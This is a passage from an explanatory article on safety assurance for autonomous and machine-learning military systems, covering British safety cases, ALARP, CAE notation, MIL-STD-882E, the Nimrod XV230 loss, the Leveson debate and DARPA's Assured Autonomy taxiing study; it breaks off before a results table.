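# Government-funded safety assurance for autonomous and machine-learning military systems

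## What a safety case is and how armed forces approve equipment

Safety assurance means showing, with reasons that other people can check, that a machine's danger to human life is acceptable. Armed forces need it because their vehicles, aircraft and weapons can kill the people who operate them and anyone nearby. Before new equipment enters service, someone must accept the remaining danger, and engineers must give that person grounds for doing so. The methods used for conventional equipment are decades old and are hard to apply to equipment that contains machine learning. Since 2017 governments, chiefly the British and American, have paid researchers to fix or replace them. Most of that research builds on the safety case, a form of argument that British policy requires of every defence acquisition programme. American programmes have traditionally scored hazards one at a time instead.

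### The argument and the people who sign it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), better known as Defence Standard 00-056, sets the safety duties of contractors who supply the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD). It requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Because the use and environment are part of the claim, a case for a supply vehicle on the roads of a fenced depot does not justify driving the same vehicle through a village.

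Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2024), the safety case covers operating and maintenance procedures and the people who carry them out, as well as the hardware. It must show that the equipment is safe as crews will actually use it, not merely that it could be safe or would be safe in an unrealistic setting. Contractors must use diverse evidence so that an error in one test report does not undermine the whole argument, and their engineering work must be able to reveal evidence against that argument as well as for it.

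Contractors often write much of the case, but they cannot approve it. Until the equipment enters service, the accountable person is the programme's Senior Responsible Owner, the official who answers for delivering it. At each main decision point, the owner signs a safety case report, which summarises the current argument. The case then passes to the User, who answers for the equipment in service and signs later reports to accept the remaining risk. Either may delegate the work to specialists or a company but remains accountable for it. Below them, named staff at Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the ministry's procurement arm, hold letters of delegation that define their safety duties and, where necessary, make them the final signatory there for key documents (DE&S, 2025).

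In the British forces, the person legally accountable for the risk to life in operations is called a duty holder. Duty holders owe a personal duty of care to the people under their command and to members of the public whom their operations may affect. The UK Ministry of Defence adopted the role in the reforms that followed the 2006 crash of a Nimrod patrol aircraft. Its introductory handbook, the *Safety "White Book"*, describes the role and the Defence Safety Authority, an independent body that regulates safety across defence and investigates accidents. In military aviation, only an Aviation Duty Holder, or the equivalent manager at a contractor that flies aircraft, can accept a risk.

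The final reader of a safety case is usually a commander or senior official, and seldom a specialist in the technology. Contractors therefore also produce a command summary, a short document for the officer in charge that lists the assumptions and limits under which the equipment is safe to use.

### Hazards and the ALARP test

Every safety case is based on a hazard analysis. A hazard is a situation that could cause harm. Engineers list the hazards, work out the sequences of events that could turn each one into an accident, and estimate how severe and how likely that accident would be. They record the results in a hazard log and update it throughout the contract. One hazard of a driverless supply vehicle is that it keeps moving towards a person. Worn brakes or a camera dazzled by low sun could cause this.

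Defence Standard 00-056 requires contractors to consider failure modes that nobody has seen before and harm from functions that work as designed. Both requirements are important for new technology. Contractors then choose controls in a fixed order of preference: removing the hazard, replacing it with something less dangerous, adding engineered barriers, changing procedures, and lastly using protective clothing and monitoring.

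British law requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A programme must adopt a further safety measure unless the money, time and lost operational usefulness involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk the measure removes. This test deliberately favours safety, so the programme must fit a second sensor to the supply vehicle even if it costs somewhat more than the value of preventing the injuries. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* gives other typical measures, including more reliable equipment, better alarms and greater separation between safety-related parts.

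Programmes weigh the cost of reducing a risk when it falls between broadly acceptable and intolerable. A programme can normally show that a broadly acceptable risk is ALARP by following current standards and good practice, but it must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost. A risk can also pass the ALARP test because no practicable measure remains, yet still be unacceptable because society would not tolerate the danger. The judgement can change over time, since a new sensor can make a control practicable that the designers rejected as too expensive some years earlier.

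British defence programmes often divide the safety case into three parts. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe this arrangement in a report that the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD). Part 1 covers the safety requirements, Part 2 argues that the design meets them, and Part 3 argues that the equipment will keep meeting them in service. Evidence for Part 3 includes the arrangements for maintenance, monitoring and operation. Engineers should record these arrangements in the case itself, according to the MOD's *SMP13. In-Service Safety Management System* (2021). The MOD's general policy, *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), groups safety cases with risk assessments, and the acquisition policy treats a safety case as a form of risk assessment that engineers carry out before anyone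 uses the equipment.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that an autonomous system makes all three parts harder. Engineers struggle to write requirements that they can show the system has met, and to find enough evidence for the design. Some protections in service have traditionally depended on a human operator, who may no longer be there. Software updates may also come faster than the signatories are used to reviewing them.

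### Claims, arguments and evidence

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a notation for setting out a safety case so that a reader can inspect each step. A claim is an assertion about the system or one of its parts. Evidence is factual material, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. A claim such as "The vehicle is acceptably safe" is too vague for any single test to support or refute, so engineers break it into sub-claims until evidence directly supports each of the lowest-level ones. Any claim they assert without support becomes an assumption.

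Each step also needs a side claim, which states why the sub-claims or evidence are enough to establish the claim above them. Engineers often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space, but a real case has to state and justify them. Goal Structuring Notation, the other common notation, came from the University of York and presents the argument as a tree of goals, strategies and supporting evidence.

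CAE limits authors to five kinds of step, called blocks. Its developers arrived at them by studying real cases written in both notations. *Assuring Transformative Technologies* (Bloomfield, 2024) lists eleven such cases, including those for a sensor in the nuclear industry, a medical device, a weapon and an electronic voting machine. The table applies all five blocks to an invented example, an unarmed supply vehicle that must stop for people while driving at up to 18 kilometres per hour.

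| Step | What it does | In the example | Side claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Gives a vague term a precise meaning | "Safe around people" becomes "stops short of anyone in its path" | On these routes, stopping short is enough to protect people |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | The sensor detects a person at least 15 metres ahead; the vehicle stops within 10 metres of that moment | The two parts cover everything needed, and nobody steps out closer than 15 metres |
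| Calculation or proof | Works out or proves a value | The stopping distance is 5.6 metres | The speed, delay and braking figures suit a loaded vehicle on wet grass |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one | The production vehicle brakes as the prototype does | Both have the same brakes, tyres and weight |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to the evidence for it | A track report records the prototype slowing by at least 4 metres per second, every second | The report is relevant and trustworthy |

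At 18 kilometres per hour the vehicle covers 5 metres each second, so it travels 2.5 metres during a half-second delay between detection and braking. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which here is 25 divided by 8, or about 3.1 metres. The total is 5.6 metres, well within the 10 metres that the safety case allows.

That arithmetic is probably the strongest part of the case. The side claim for the decomposition is far weaker, because people do step out from behind parked lorries. A reviewer who writes down this objection has produced a defeater, which is a stated reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. The engineers must answer it in the case. They might do so by lowering the speed near parked vehicles, and would then need to add claims and evidence about speed control.

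Many projects face the same claims and doubts, so some arguments are worth writing once and adapting. An argument template, which many engineers call a pattern, is a reusable part of a safety case. Templates differ in how much thinking they leave to the user. Bloomfield and colleagues contrast a legal form for a will, where the user fills in the details, with a blank word-processor template that handles only the routine parts. For autonomous systems, they wanted templates to serve as scaffolding, with enough discussion for engineers to work out where their own system differs.

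### Where machine learning breaks the chain

Machine learning makes the claim about the sensor difficult to support. Programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions, but a machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training on data. To build a detector of people, developers might collect many thousands of images, mark the people in them and run a training procedure. The procedure adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model, often a neural network with millions of such numbers, until the model's outputs largely match the marks. Nobody writes a rule for what a person looks like, and developers can rarely point to the part of the network that would recognise somebody crouching in tall grass.

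Engineers ordinarily assure software by linking each safety requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. This is harder for a trained component because, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out, a requirement may trace only to an entire network or a broad set of training data. The range of possible images is also too large to describe formally, so engineers use informal requirements, such as detecting objects in air space, and no test campaign can guarantee that the component meets them. The Adelard team recommended that projects define a threshold of acceptable performance as clearly as they can and justify any shortfall in full. Setting that threshold takes knowledge of both risk and machine learning, because someone has to turn a statistical measure of confidence into a judgement about danger to people.

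The current Issue 8 of Defence Standard 00-056 Part 1, dated 14 October 2023, normally requires contractors to keep records that trace every safety requirement in both directions. In notes to those clauses, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that this may be impossible where a product contains machine learning. The contractor must then offer other arguments that the requirements have been implemented, and document the approach in a safety management plan agreed with the ministry. Under another note, engineers must analyse each unexpected behaviour of an autonomous system and establish whether it is part of the design or counter-evidence to the safety case.

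Contractors are therefore largely free to choose their own argument, and they had this freedom before the interest in machine learning. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how Issue 3 of the standard, which the ministry released in January 2005, moved away from prescribed processes and towards goals that suppliers justify through safety cases. The change suited off-the-shelf products, whose makers had never followed a military process, but it worked less well for software. The MOD declared its separate software standard, 00-55, obsolete in April 2005 and expected 00-056 to supply the guidance. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), several attempts to provide that guidance failed, people kept downloading the obsolete standard in large numbers, and the ministry decided to bring it back.

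The current version of Defence Standard 00-055 Part 1 is Issue 5, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021). It applies to software and programmable hardware, and focuses mainly on design integrity, the extent to which a design is free of flaws that could contribute to a hazard. Under the Defence Safety Authority's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for munitions and explosives, for example, the parties agree on an open standard for the software and on how much safety evidence it needs. The code also provides for an independent technical evaluation.

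### The American method: a score for each hazard

The US counterpart is MIL-STD-882, a standard practice for system safety that dates back to the 1960s. Its aim is to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risk from those that remain. The current issue is revision E (2012) with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. A standards catalogue lists this version as the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). If a contract invokes the standard without naming specific tasks, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* makes only the definitions and general requirements in sections 3 and 4 mandatory.

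American engineers identify hazards much as their British colleagues do, then place each one in a matrix. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* has four categories of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and six levels of probability, from frequent down to eliminated. Together these give a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. A collision that could kill someone is catastrophic, so the risk is high if engineers expect it occasionally in the life of the vehicle, serious if they judge it remote, and medium if they judge it improbable. The level determines who may accept the risk. Under the Pentagon's acquisition instructions, a programme manager can accept a medium or low risk, but a serious one goes to the programme executive officer above, and a high one goes to the service's acquisition executive.

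British contractors also use risk matrices where the ministry calls for them, so daily engineering work under the two methods overlaps. The methods differ at approval. A British signatory judges a single argument that the whole system is safe for its intended use and applies the ALARP test to the remaining risk, whereas an American official accepts individual risks, and each risk's score determines how senior that official must be. The matrix makes hazards easy to compare and makes it fairly clear who must sign. It contains no overall argument that a reviewer could check for missing hazards or faulty inferences, though a contract can also require a safety assessment report that gathers the results. A safety case provides that argument, but its value depends heavily on the honesty and skill of the people who write and read it.

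The matrix works poorly for software because engineers have no sound way to estimate how often a software function will fail. Revision E therefore replaces probability with a measure of the software's control. Smith (2012), an engineer at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, places this assessment within the mandatory part of the process in the conference presentation *MIL-STD-882E*. Engineers assign each function to one of five software control categories. The highest is for software that commands hazardous equipment when no one and nothing else can intervene in time, and the lowest is for software that does not affect safety. Category and severity together determine how rigorously the team must analyse and test the function.

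The detector on the supply vehicle would fall in the highest category if nothing else could stop the vehicle. An independent safety mechanism would move it down one category, but because a failure could still kill someone, the detector would need the same maximum level of rigour. This requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. If the team doesn't complete that work, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high. For a trained detector, code analysis is the least informative of these tasks. It can show that the program runs the network correctly, but the decision to brake depends on millions of numbers learned in training rather than written by a programmer.

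## 2006 to 2017: the Nimrod crash and the dispute over whether safety cases work

A safety case sets out a whole argument for its reviewers, but it does little good unless they inspect it. When one of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, the fleet had a signed safety case that an independent adviser had approved. The inquiry into the loss changed how Britain regulates military flying and gave critics of safety cases their best-known example.

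### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was supporting NATO and Afghan troops over Helmand Province and had just refuelled from a tanker. Charles Haddon-Cave (2013) described the accident to an oil industry conference in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling, the crew received two almost simultaneous warnings, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist further aft. Within two minutes, a camera operator reported flames behind the starboard engines. The pilots sent a Mayday and turned for Kandahar, but six minutes after the first fire warning a Harrier crew saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. They could not have fought the fire because it began in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody could reach in flight and that had no automatic extinguishers.

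Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, spent two years investigating at the Defence Secretary's request and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. The fire started in a dry bay, a compartment that should contain no fuel but sits beside a fuel tank, where a duct carried air at about 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed through a valve during refuelling, run back along the aircraft's skin and seeped in through joints near the duct. His second candidate was a leaking fuel coupling.

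If the overflow was the cause, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, points out in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* that the valve and the duct both worked as designed. (Haddon-Cave has nonetheless called the crash "a pure technical failure" in speeches since.) The danger came from how the parts were arranged, and it had built up over decades. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning pack in about 1979, which needed hot air throughout the flight, and then added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

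### What the safety case contained

The purpose of the Nimrod safety case was to find that sort of danger. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft, carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

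Haddon-Cave blamed all three in his executive summary, which the training company Parallel Project Training reprints in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" (unresolved) and 30% "Unclassified" (risk not graded). Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company's representatives gave the impression that they had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much they had left undone.

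The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge, and it signed off the reports without reading them carefully. It then graded the remaining hazards itself and marked H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later told the inquest that his team had rated an explosion in the dry bay "improbable", and that a higher rating would have required further action. QinetiQ's staff also signed without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

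Most of the mistakes in the safety case were simple factual errors. The table compares some of them with the aircraft's actual state, as the Military Aviation Authority describes it.

| What the authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| Crews used the hot duct only when starting engines | They used it routinely throughout the flight |
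| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition elsewhere |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006 |

The leak a fortnight in the last row amounts to 26 a year, which would take 26 million flying hours a year at one leak per million hours. If that rate was for a whole aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly day and night to produce that many leaks, and the air force had only a few dozen.

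People who flew or serviced the aircraft could have quickly corrected most of these statements. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, helped write the case, and very few there knew it existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

Haddon-Cave traced the carelessness to everyone's assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those who wrote and reviewed the safety case thought they were documenting something already known. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the crash. Even allowing for hindsight, this verdict is hard to dispute. The engineers had listed and numbered the fire risk from the duct but failed to assess it properly. They never identified the danger from the overflow valve just forward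 of the bay, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape there during refuelling and get back into the fuselage. The project team, which Haddon-Cave wrote had "outsourced its thinking", did not make up for these gaps.

*The Nimrod Review* blames financial pressure in the ministry as well as the paperwork. The ministry had been cutting and reorganising since its 1998 defence review, and its logistics branch was trying to reduce its costs by 20% over five years. Chapter 13 describes how financial targets displaced airworthiness as a priority.

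### What changed

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod safety case was typical of its kind. His *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) listed a dozen common faults of military safety cases. Consultants padded the cases to justify their invoices, sometimes without having seen the aircraft. Auditors checked that the process had been followed but did not check the content. Authors set out to argue that a platform was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

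Others had already made similar complaints. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. In January 2008, Tim Kelly of the University of York warned about the "apologetic" safety case, in which engineers make excuses for the faults of a design that is already fixed. He also warned that large coloured diagrams give readers unearned confidence, and that fewer people had the skills to challenge a safety case than to write one.

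Haddon-Cave still wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, and he has called them invaluable when used properly. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" to remind authors that their job was to manage a danger rather than assume it away. He wanted the services and their regulator to write them in-house and keep them fairly short, with maintainers and crews playing a major role. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009).

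The largest change was a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. It began work on 1 April 2010 with about 250 staff under a three-star officer who answers to the Defence Secretary (Atherton 2014, *The UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA)*). FlightGlobal reported that within six weeks the authority had issued its first guidance to duty holders on their legal accountability. Haddon-Cave had found it hard to tell who in the ministry was responsible for what, and the duty holder role was meant to fix this.

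The new approach to safety cases took hold less firmly. The name "Risk Case" did not last, and contractors still write much of the material. The Military Aviation Authority's audits later found that project teams poorly understood the purpose of a safety case, and that many cases collected evidence without connecting it to a claim. The authority commissioned research from Niteworks, a partnership of the ministry, industry and universities. In October 2016, seven years after the Review, Niteworks recommended that regulations define a safety case as an argument that starts early, covers training and people as well as equipment, and continues through the aircraft's life. The authority agreed with the recommendation.

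### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that better rules for writing safety cases can solve the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) opposed basing American regulation on them. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will look for tests it passed, and will probably stop once the argument seems complete.

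An outside reviewer may not help much. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an engineers' mailing-list thread named after a newspaper article, Leveson argued that reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors, and that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. She also objected on practical grounds that every safety case is different, so regulators need enough expertise to judge each argument afresh, and she did not believe the US government would pay for that expertise. She had also heard from companies that hoped to use safety cases to avoid the hazard analysis that existing standards required.

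Leveson preferred prescriptive regulation, in which the authorities lay down the process and the developer follows it. In later messages in the thread (2014), she said this was because a developer who must carry out a fixed set of analyses does not choose which facts to show the regulator. She pointed to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an outstanding record and uses no safety cases.

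SUBSAFE shows that an organisation can be very safe without safety cases, but not that safety cases would have made it less safe. Leveson warned in the same exchange that linking national accident rates to styles of regulation is "dicey at best". That warning counts against the claim in her 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had suffered much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* noted how much attention this "bold statement" had attracted. Offshore drilling was dangerous before anyone required safety cases for it, and Britain adopted them there because the Piper Alpha platform had exploded.

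### The replies

Les Chambers, an engineer who had written the safety case for a ventilation and cooling system on an underground railway in Asia, answered Leveson in the thread. He argued that developers under any regime present evidence to a regulator and can be selective about it, and that a regulator can learn very little about the quality of a design review from a record that it took place. He listed disasters that had got past various regulators, including Fukushima, where experts had written about the flooding of backup generators before the tsunami. On his own project, the rail standards prescribed the engineering process in detail and also required a safety case. Leveson replied that this safety case was merely a final report on prescribed work, and that she objected to regimes in which developers decide for themselves how to reach the goal.

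This exchange narrows the disagreement a good deal. Leveson objects to letting the argument replace mandatory analysis, but has little objection to writing the argument down. A regulator can require both the written argument and the analysis.

Others doubted that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked in the same thread why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer from it "in spades". A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another discussion on the list, knew companies that submitted the same material for the same equipment under both regimes, and had seen no systematic bias among safety case assessors. Testimony from experienced people about their own profession has some value, but people are poor at noticing their own confirmation bias.

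John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the committee that writes a standard for rule-based approval must have had reasons to think the evidence it demands is enough. Its members have in effect constructed a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, but they generally do not record the argument. An engineer with an unusual system therefore can't check whether the committee's reasons still apply. This is a serious problem for new technology such as machine-learning components, which have very little of the historical precedent on which Leveson's preferred rules rest.

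Defenders of safety cases also proposed ways to make authors challenge their own arguments. John McDermid and Kelly, both at York, advised the Nimrod inquiry that a case should claim "the risks are controlled" and point out where they are not. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues classified the logical errors that can undermine a case in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, which gives reviewers specific errors to look for. British researchers later ran workshops to collect defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety argument. Richard Hawkins of York proposes another method in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) and notes that Leveson's criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's.

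None of this removes the bias entirely. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) says a safety case free of it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write. Independent review is the usual remedy, and QinetiQ was the Nimrod's independent reviewer. Its staff were nominally separate from the people who wrote the safety case, but they never established what their role was and went along with everyone else. A reviewer needs the time, skill and standing to say no, and it probably helps if finding a fault counts as success.

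### Measuring whether safety cases work

Both sides argued largely from examples. NASA, which has an interest in certifying aircraft systems, paid for two reviews of the evidence. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) classified twelve uses of assurance cases from different industries and surveyed methods for evaluating them. Their *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017) drew on more than 50 published sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners to present the evidence for and against each of seven claimed benefits.

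A review of this kind can establish what practitioners believe a safety case does for them and how it might do it, but not whether it reduces accidents, because nobody has built the same equipment with and without one. The York researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins cite the 2017 review for the many benefits that proponents claim, and they accept confirmation bias as a credible objection. They reject as false another common complaint, that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

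It would be easier to test whether safety cases help readers find faults. An experimenter could plant known faults in a safety case, give it to one group of engineers, give another group the same facts as a plain report, and count the faults each group finds. Much of the published research measures something else. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) examines practitioners' opinions. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports that researchers who propose ways to calculate confidence in an argument numerically usually offer one worked example with a plausible answer and seldom run a controlled experiment. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon also cautions that translating arguments into formal logic may not improve them enough to justify the effort and could reduce the number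 of people able to read them.

A planted-fault experiment would also miss much of what went wrong on the Nimrod. Readers at a desk can notice that a conclusion does not follow, but someone has to inspect the bay to discover that it has no fire extinguisher.

The same limit applies to automated readers. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested four large language models as reviewers of assurance cases. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT 4.1 did best. The models found and described some genuine faults, but they also invented others, and many of their comments were too general to help the people writing the case. The researchers concluded that such models could assist human reviewers but not yet replace them. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are out of date, but a stronger model given only the document still cannot check it against the aircraft.

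## 2017 to 2020: the first US programme on assurance for systems that learn

Unlike the Nimrod safety case, which was already wrong when it was signed, a safety case for a machine-learning system can be right when the owner signs it and become wrong later, because developers retrain the system or its surroundings stop resembling the training data. In August 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a programme called Assured Autonomy to deal with this problem. Its researchers wanted part of the safety argument to run on board as a calculation that could slow or stop the vehicle when the argument no longer held.

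### Why the older methods fail

Engineers cannot trace a safety requirement through a trained network as they can through written code. This is a particular obstacle in aviation because civil certification assumes that engineers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before the aircraft operates, as a team led by Collins Aerospace explains on the programme's Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. Military procurement refers to the civil process.

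A neural network that the programme used to steer an aircraft on the ground does not fit this assumption. Its overall requirement is to estimate, from a camera image, how far the nose wheel is from the runway's centreline. But there are no low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from, that connect this overall requirement to the network's two million or more adjustable numbers.

Testing cannot fill the gap. Each image has 360 by 200 pixels with three colour values each, or 216,000 values. With 256 possible levels for each value, the number of possible images is about 520,000 digits long. Almost all of them are noise that no camera would produce, but nobody can specify which ones a camera would produce. Real-world trials are also too slow. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for bidders by the programme's manager, cites a RAND Corporation estimate that traditional testing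 of self-driving cars would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. About 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 500 years to cover that distance.

Developers usually measure a trained network by its accuracy on images they held back from training. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that this figure can inspire too much confidence, because it assumes that future data will mostly resemble past data. An enemy has good reason to present the network with data unlike those it was trained on.

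Retraining makes matters worse. When a programmer changes one routine in conventional software, engineers can work out which other routines depend on it and retest those. Retraining can change all of a network's numbers at once, and a network that has improved on foggy images may have become less accurate on clear ones. Evidence about the old version therefore does not automatically apply to the new one, and a fleet that had driven most of its 11 billion miles might have to start again. Some systems keep learning in service, whereas existing approaches assume that learning stops at deployment, according to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*. Developers can satisfy that assumption by freezing the network, but the weather and other operating conditions will still change.

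### Continual assurance

As a solution, DARPA proposed "continual assurance", in which engineers would make a provisional assurance case during design and the system would monitor, update and evaluate it during operation. Neema called the support for such a case "conditional evidence". For example, a proof about a neural network might hold only for images similar to its training data. Onboard software would check that condition, and the proof would not count as evidence when the condition was not met.

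The launch announcement from DARPA (2017) gave driverless vehicles and unmanned aircraft as examples of the systems it had in mind. The agency divided the work into four areas: design and verification tools, monitoring and control, assurance cases that a computer can evaluate, and vehicles on which to try everything out. It planned three phases lasting 18, 15 and 15 months, from 2018 to 2022. Neema's briefing included these targets:

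| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities describing a system that engineers can analyse | 10 or more, with no machine-learning components | 20, with 1–2 such components | 40, with 2–4 | 100, with 4–6 |
| Extra computing load from monitoring | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in one case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
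| Physical trials needed for assurance | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth of that | A hundredth | A thousandth |

The last row is the most ambitious because it would reduce physical testing to between 10 and 100 trials. That would be enough only if the models and simulations replacing the rest were very accurate. Neema described the figures as illustrative and asked bidders to propose their own. DARPA's public account of the first phase includes no results measured against them.

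DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows $15.7 million for the programme in fiscal year 2018, $17.5 million in 2019 and a request for $25.6 million in 2020, or almost $59 million over three years. The research institute SRI International puts its share at $2.02 million in *DARPA Assured Autonomy*. HigherGov's *FA875018C0092*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, lists another of the programme's contracts, for a project based in Malibu, California. Its potential value rose from just under $10 million to $12.6 million, and the government extended its possible end date from May 2022 to September 2024.

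### The taxiing study: the argument and the measure

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) gives the fullest published example of a dynamic assurance case from the programme's early years, for an unmanned aircraft that taxis autonomously. Asaadi, Denney and Pai worked on it with the industrial partner that supplied the taxiing system. They were at the contractor SGT, which DARPA lists as working with Boeing on this problem.

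The case starts with a conventional argument that people write and read before the mission. Its safety claim is that the aircraft will not veer off the side of the runway. The researchers supported this with a narrower claim that is easier to measure: the nose wheel stays within 2 metres of the centreline. They reasoned that an aircraft close to the line is less likely to run off the edge. Professional pilots helped set the performance objectives. Obstacles on the runway need a separate claim, which the study left out.

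Asaadi and colleagues would revise this written argument only between missions, because its purpose is to persuade people. During a mission, the aircraft's software needs a number it can act on, so they defined an assurance measure, the probability that the claim is true at a given moment. If *x* is the aircraft's true distance from the centreline in metres, the measure is Pr(|*x*| < 2).

The aircraft can't observe *x* directly. A camera on the wing points towards the nose, and a neural network of about 100 layers uses each image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and how far its heading has drifted. A conventional controller steers by these two estimates. If the network is wrong, the controller will steer the wrong way, and the error can't be detected from the estimates alone.

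To calculate the probability, the researchers built a dynamic Bayesian network. This is a model of how uncertain quantities affect each other from one moment to the next, and it revises its probabilities as new observations arrive. It divides the width of the runway into nine bands, seven of them within the 2-metre limit, and gives each band a probability of containing the aircraft. The calculation has four steps:

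1. The model predicts the aircraft's current band from its probable position a moment ago and the two estimates that the controller then steered by.
2. A separate set of 280 decision trees, trained on runway images with known positions, assigns its own probabilities to the bands from the current image.
3. A detector checks whether the image is unlike the training images. If it is, the model relies less on what the image appears to show.
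4. The model combines this information and adds up the probabilities of the seven inner bands.

In one example from the study, the total was about 95%. The model can also forecast two seconds ahead, in six steps of a third of a second each. The researchers chose two seconds based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the limit. The forecast becomes less certain with each step because no new images arrive to correct it.

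### The response when the measure falls

The researchers treated the claim as false once the model gave a probability of at least 30% that the aircraft was outside the limit. In the example above, that probability is 5%, so the aircraft can continue. If sun glare reduced the measure from 95% to 65%, the probability of being outside would be 35% and the claim would be treated as false. The aircraft's software commands it to stop, slow down or continue based on this result and on how likely the aircraft is to run off the runway from its current state.

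Engineers at the partner company helped choose the 30% threshold by judgement. A lower threshold would make the aircraft stop too often, and a higher one would let it wander. A threshold this high is easier to defend because crossing the 2-metre line is not in itself an accident.

On its own, the threshold would not stop an aircraft that had no useful information about its position. When observations are unlike the data behind the model, its prediction step spreads the probability evenly across the nine bands. The researchers considered this an advantage because it accurately reflects the lack of information. But only two of the bands lie outside the limit, so an even spread gives them a combined probability of 22%, which is below the threshold. The team also calculated the measure for a tighter limit of 1.43 metres, which its partner had asked for. An even spread would put 44% of the probability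 outside that limit, which is above the threshold.

### What the taxiing tests found

The team tested the model in a commercial flight simulator, where the aircraft's true position is always known. They built the model from about 37,000 images, then tested it in weather and at times of day that were new to both the model and the neural network. They compared two ways of judging whether the aircraft was within 2 metres of the line: accepting the neural network's estimate without adjustment, and applying the 30% rule to the model's probability. The table converts their results to percentages.

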